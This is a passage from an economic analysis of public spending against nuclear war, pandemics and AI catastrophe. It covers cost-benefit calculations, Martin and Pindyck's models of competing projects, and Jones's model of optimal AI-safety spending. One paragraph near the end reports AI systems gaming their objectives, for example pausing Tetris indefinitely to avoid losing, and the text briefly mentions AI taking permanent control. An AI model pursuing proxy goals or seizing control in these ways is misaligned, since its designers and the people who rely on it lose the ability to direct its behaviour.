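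Willingness to pay would be hard to measure. People can name generous sums in a survey because they don't have to pay them, and the survey on extinction shows how much their views can change with a prompt. Willingness to pay also sets only an upper limit on the budget and doesn't show that a refuge is the best use of the money. A citizen who would give $5 a year for future generations might rather spend it on stockpiling fuel and spare parts in New Zealand.

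## Public spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disaster

Shulman and Thornley estimate that a $400 billion American program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disaster would be worth its cost even counting only the benefits to Americans alive today. They calculate those benefits as a transport department would for a new safety rule, except that nobody has measured how much risk the program would remove. For refuges, by contrast, they would base the budget on citizens' concern for future generations.

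### From a century's risk to $646 billion

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the coming century they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17 percent

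Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85 percent per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The program would pay for prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. It would also pay for arms-control work and for research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley expect all this to lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 to 1.75 percent. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points:

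0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 American lives saved in expectation

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The program therefore costs about $1,200 per American and is worth about $1,960. The $7 million value of a statistical life is the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's 2021 range, and 7 percent is the higher of the two standard discount rates. Shulman and Thornley also round the cost up from $320 billion and assume that the government pays it all at the start, while the benefit arrives only after ten years. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion.

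At these values the program breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.1 × 400 / 646, or about 0.06 points. Less cautious values raise the ratio above 20:

| Assumptions, changed one after another | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious values | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| $11.8 million per life, the department's main figure for 2021 | $1.1 trillion | 2.7 |
| Discount rate of 3 percent | $1.6 trillion | 4 |
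| Risk falls by 0.5 points instead of 0.1 | $8 trillion | 20 |

The first two changes raise the ratio by a factor of 2.5, and both are based on official figures. The last raises it by a factor of five and is based on the authors' judgment that 0.5 points is the better estimate. That estimate would mean the program prevents more than a quarter of the catastrophes it targets.

### One world in a thousand

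Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a huge set of worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about, with each kind appearing as often as the evidence suggests it should. They claim that the program would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, and call this a low bar.

The picture makes the claim easier to grasp but adds no evidence. At the cautious values, the program breaks even at about one world in 1,600, which nobody can intuitively distinguish from one in 1,000. At $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the threshold falls to one in 4,000, which leaves more room for error.

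A better way to test the claim is to ask what share of the risk the program has to remove. That depends on how large the risk is to begin with:

| Ten-year risk without the program | Share the program must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 5.8% | 1% |
| 1.85% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 62% |
| Below 0.06% | Impossible |

The starting figure may be too high because Ord's numbers for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophes, and AI could permanently take control from humanity without killing 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill that many, which depends on the disputed science of nuclear winter. Leaving out nuclear war lowers the ten-year risk to 1.35 percent. But the figure may also be too low, because it excludes engineered pandemics that kill billions but from which humanity recovers.

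Spreading the AI risk evenly over the century probably understates the risk this decade. In a 2022 survey, machine learning researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2059. By February 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system, by a somewhat different definition, around mid-2030. If half of Ord's 10 percent AI risk falls in the next ten years, the total risk for the decade is about 5.8 percent, as shown in the top row of the table.

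### Which parts of the program pay

Ord raised several objections when Shulman and Thornley posted a draft online. One was that if a package barely passes the test on average, some of its parts probably fail. A government that applied the test properly would fund only the parts that pass, and might spend much less than $400 billion. Thornley agreed that this was important, but thought each part would plausibly pass if the calculation used more reasonable values instead of the cautious ones.

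The next table uses the chapter's cost estimates for a rough check. It applies the cautious values to each part and compares the required cut in risk with that part's share of the ten-year risk.

| Part of the program | Cost over ten years | Break-even cut in total risk | As a share of the risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pandemic measures | $300 billion | 0.046 points | 15% |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory alone | $122 billion | 0.019 points | 6% |
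| Nuclear measures | $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.3% |
| AI safety and governance | $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.15% |

Pandemic measures account for 94 percent of the itemized cost and are by far the hardest to justify. The AI work is justified if it removes 1/700 of the AI risk, so it would still be justified if Ord's estimate of that risk were many times too high.

But the pandemic measures should also make pandemics like Covid less likely, and this benefit rests on better evidence. One estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, cutting the chance to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of one-fifth is easily achievable. Nobody has shown that it is, but a smaller cut would be enough if the measures also reduce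 the risk of far worse pandemics. With both benefits counted, the measures would cover their cost if they cut each risk by about 8 or 9 percent.

Ord also pointed out that the result does not carry over to smaller countries. Britain has a fifth of the American population and, by his estimate, values a life at about a fifth as much, so the same package would be worth only a twenty-fifth as much to it, and even the ratio of 20 would drop to 0.8. Thornley replied that countries could share the cost. Ord answered that such agreements are hard to reach even when everyone would gain from them. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a counterexample. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cost-benefit analysis showed that the United States would gain from acting alone and would gain more if others joined. The same is true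 of the American program if its estimates are right, but Britain would not gain from funding such a program alone.

A third objection was that officials distrust cost-benefit analyses that depend on speculative numbers. Thornley answered that a speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high if it is unbiased. The optimizer's curse makes that condition hard to meet for measures chosen because they looked promising.

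### What a life is worth

Shulman and Thornley's result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life, because the only benefit they count is deaths averted. The table varies that value while holding the 0.1-point cut and the 7 percent discount rate fixed.

| Value of averting one American death | Benefit | Ratio | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $4.6 billion | 0.01 | 8.7 points |
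| $1.3 million (world average in the vaccine-factory model) | $120 billion | 0.3 | 0.33 points |
| $7 million | $646 billion | 1.6 | 0.06 points |
| $11.8 million | $1.1 trillion | 2.7 | 0.04 points |
| $14.2 million (the department's value for 2025) | $1.3 trillion | 3.3 | 0.03 points |

At $50,000 per life, the program could never pass, because it would have to remove more than four times the entire ten-year risk. This is partly because the table counts only Americans. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide, and counting all of them at $50,000 each raises the ratio to 0.3.

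American health researchers often use $50,000 as the most a treatment should cost for each year of healthy life it adds. Shulman and Thornley note that this threshold dates from the 1990s and has not kept up with inflation. Doubling it to $100,000 gives the program a benefit of $412 billion, which just covers the cost. At the old threshold, the benefit is $206 billion, and the program costs more than its benefit unless it cuts the risk by about 0.2 percentage points.

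The program looks worse by a donor's test of cost per life saved. Saving 5 million lives for $400 billion costs $80,000 per life, compared with $5,500 for malaria nets. If the program cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the cost would fall to $16,000 per life, still nearly three times that of nets. The AI part alone would match the nets' cost per life if $10 billion removed about 3.5 percent of the decade's AI risk. These comparisons leave out future generations.

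### When good projects compete

One project can change what another is worth. Shulman and Thornley give an invented example. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance and the observatory would halve the second. Either project alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. Together they remove 0.75, so the second project adds only 0.25. If each costs as much as removing 0.3 points of risk is worth, each would pass a cost-benefit test on its own, but the government should pay for only one.

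Those two projects compete because they address the same danger, but large projects against unrelated dangers also affect one another. In Martin and Pindyck's example of disasters that would each halve future consumption, society would give up 33 percent of its consumption to avert one if it were the only threat, and 40 percent if there were a second. The second danger makes people poorer in the future, so whatever the first project saves for them is worth more, provided that η, the measure of risk aversion, is above 1.

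The same effect works in reverse once society deals with one of the dangers. People can then expect to be richer, so protecting them from the other danger is worth less, and they have already paid for the first project. Martin and Pindyck express this by converting benefits and costs into utility. If w is the largest share of consumption that society would give up forever to avert a catastrophe, and τ is the share that averting it would cost, then

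B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

The benefits B of several projects add up, while the costs multiply. Society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + sum of all B) / (product of all (1 + K))

If society is going to avert catastrophe 1 anyway, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if

B₂ / K₂ > 1 + B₁

If η is 2 and society would give up 50 percent of its consumption to avert the first catastrophe, B₁ is 1. Society would give up 20 percent to avert the second, so B₂ is 0.25. Averting it would cost 15 percent, so K₂ is 0.18. The second project would easily be worth doing if it were the only one. But its benefit-cost ratio, B₂/K₂, is only 1.4 and the hurdle is 2, so society should not avert the second catastrophe. The project would be worth doing only if it cost less than about 11 percent of consumption.

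For small projects, the hurdle is barely above 1. The $400 billion program's benefit of $646 billion, spread over ten years, is about half a percent of 2018 American consumption. That would raise the hurdle for the next project from 1 to roughly 1.005, an increase far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates. The ordinary rule of funding every project that passes is therefore safe for a program of this size.

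However, many small projects can add up to a large one. Suppose society faces a long list of dangers, and averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. Society should avert 17 of them if η is 2, but only six if η is 4.

Choosing the best project first and then looking for the next best doesn't reliably work either. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting one catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while averting each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5 percent and costs 20 percent. Society should avert the big one if it can avert only one, but if it can avert any number, it does best by averting only the two smaller ones.

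Martin and Pindyck also apply their rule to seven real dangers, using numbers that they describe as rough. All seven pass when judged separately:

| Danger | Cost of averting it | Worth at η = 2 | Avert? | Worth at η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
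| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Greater risk aversion raises the value of all three projects, but it makes the climate project worth doing and the bioterrorism and storm projects no longer worth doing. A climate catastrophe in this model is unlikely but would cut consumption by a fifth on average, and a very risk-averse society cares most about losses that large. The costs in the table are much less well supported than the rule, since nobody knows, for example, whether spending 3 percent of consumption would prevent bioterrorism.

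### Catastrophes that kill

The 2015 model treats every disaster as a loss of consumption and converts deaths into equivalent consumption losses. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), Martin and Pindyck model deaths directly. They take the value of a statistical life to be about seven times a person's lifetime consumption. With η at 2, one death is then as bad as a permanent 88 percent fall in one person's consumption.

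This makes a deadly disaster far worse than an impoverishing one of the same size. A pandemic that kills 5 percent of the population, about the share that the 1918 flu killed in Europe and the United States by their figures, does as much harm as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption. Society would therefore give up much more to avoid it than to avoid a 5 percent fall in consumption, and projects compete more when society would give up more for each one. In an earlier version, Pindyck and Martin warn that averting a major pandemic might crowd out a policy against extreme climate change.

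The simple hurdle of 1 + B₁ no longer applies when some disasters kill people, because the model counts the losses of the living and the dead differently. A planner has to calculate total welfare in four cases, averting neither danger, only the first, only the second, or both, and choose the case with the highest result.

In the less severe of the two main scenarios, pandemics strike once in 50 years on average and kill an average of 4 percent of the population. Society would give up around 10 percent of its consumption to eliminate them. About 40 percent of that amount is due to the background risk of deep recessions. The scenario is much more pessimistic than the epidemic record used for the vaccine-factory estimate. It implies a pandemic that kills at least 4 percent of the population about once in 130 years, whereas in the vaccine model even a pandemic like that of 1918 occurs only once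 in 790 years.

Values of life inferred from small risks also produce strange totals when added up over a whole population. At seven times lifetime consumption per person, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, which is nearly four times what Martin and Pindyck expect the economy to produce in 40 years and more than any society could pay. Martin and Pindyck accept that the method overstates what people would pay when many lives are at stake, but find that even a value less than half as high justifies giving up 4 to 9 percent of consumption. Shulman and Thornley avoid most of this problem because they price a change of 0.055 points in each person's risk, which is closer to the small risks from which economists infer the value of a life.

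### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones looks for the best level of spending instead of testing a fixed package. He notes that during the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think that AI poses at least as large a risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that comes to about 6 percent of GDP a year.

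That is what removing the whole risk would be worth. To find out how much society should actually spend, Jones adds the effectiveness of the spending. Society divides its output between consumption c and risk reduction x. The chance of extinction is δ(x), which falls as x rises, and V is the value of the future if humanity survives. Society chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where β discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would if people consumed it. Rearranging that condition gives

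x / c = effectiveness × δ × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is βV, measured in units of current consumption.

Suppose the period is a decade, in which an American consumes about $650,000, and a life is worth $10 million, or roughly 15 times as much. The formula then gives these levels of spending, as a share of consumption:

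| Effect of 1% more spending | Remaining risk of 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.15% | 0.75% |
| Risk falls by 0.1% | 0.15% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Risk falls by 0.5% | 0.75% | 7.5% | 38% |

Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified even if future generations are given no weight. A major reason is the high value of life relative to consumption, which makes even a small risk a large expected loss. But the table shows that spending on a 1 percent risk could reasonably be 0.15 percent of consumption or 7.5 percent, depending only on how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

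Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares scenarios from human extinction to extreme abundance, and similarly finds that even a low probability of extinction justifies large investments in AI safety. In some of its cases, a typical person would prefer that nobody build this kind of AI. If delaying or forgoing the technology removes more risk than research does, the best use of a safety budget may be to make a delay possible.

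Jones's figure of one percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley allow about $1 billion a year for AI, and estimate that actual annual spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI is less than $100 million. The recommendations differ so much because Shulman and Thornley add up the cost of work that people have already proposed, while Jones calculates how much would be worth spending if more money kept lowering the risk. His figure therefore depends on whether the hundredth billion dollars would still buy useful research.

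There is little evidence on how much AI safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe. Researchers have documented many cases in which an AI system pursued a goal its designers did not intend. One system paused a game of Tetris indefinitely, which kept it from losing. Another, trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. Experiments on such systems can show whether a technique fixes a particular fault in a particular system, but nobody has estimated how much such a fix changes the probability of catastrophe.

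The rest is judgment, such as the assumption in the comparison with resilient foods that doubling the work on AI safety would avert 3 percent of the risk. If $10 billion achieved that, it would cut the ten-year risk by about 0.03 percentage points, or 20 times the break-even figure for the AI part of the program. If it achieved a hundredth as much, the AI part would not break even at the cautious values. Estimates of the risk itself vary less. The median researcher in the 2022 survey gave a 5 percent chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the existential risk before 2070 above 10 percent. In an earlier survey, small differences in wording changed researchers' answers implausibly, so agreement within a factor of two may be partly luck.

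### Preparation that costs little if nobody needs it

AI could also cause trouble without escaping human control. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that AI's total capacity for intellectual work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Governments might then have to deal in quick succession with new weapons, attempts to seize power with AI, claims to resources in space, and questions about what rights digital minds should have.

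Human decisions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

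They recommend preparing even though none of this is certain to happen. The case is strongest where unnecessary preparation would cost little. Suppose a government spends $50 million on drafting laws for digital minds and resources in space. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, the work pays for itself if it lowers the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 13 million. If there is only a 10 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within the decade, the work has to lower the risk by 1 in 1.3 million if the explosion happens.

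*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes other measures that fit this description, such as teaching officials about the problems in advance and building AI tools that help people make decisions together. The tools would be useful even if progress stayed slow. But spreading data centers and chip production across several democratic countries could cost a great deal whether or not an intelligence explosion comes, so it is justified only if the explosion is much more likely.

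Waiting is also less attractive here than it was with the asteroid that might have hit the Earth in 2032, because some of these preparations work only if they are made early. Countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead in AI, but the leader may refuse once it knows its position. Superintelligent AI could help with many later problems, but it can't reopen negotiations once the leading country no longer needs them.

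However, a low price does not guarantee a benefit. Nobody can tell whether a draft law lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 13 million or raises it by as much. It could raise the risk, for instance, by committing governments to rules written before anyone understood the technology. The harm term from the swine flu calculation applies here too, and for a $50 million project even a tiny harm can outweigh the cost. Preparations that governments can easily revise, such as training and research, are therefore safer than treaties and property rights.
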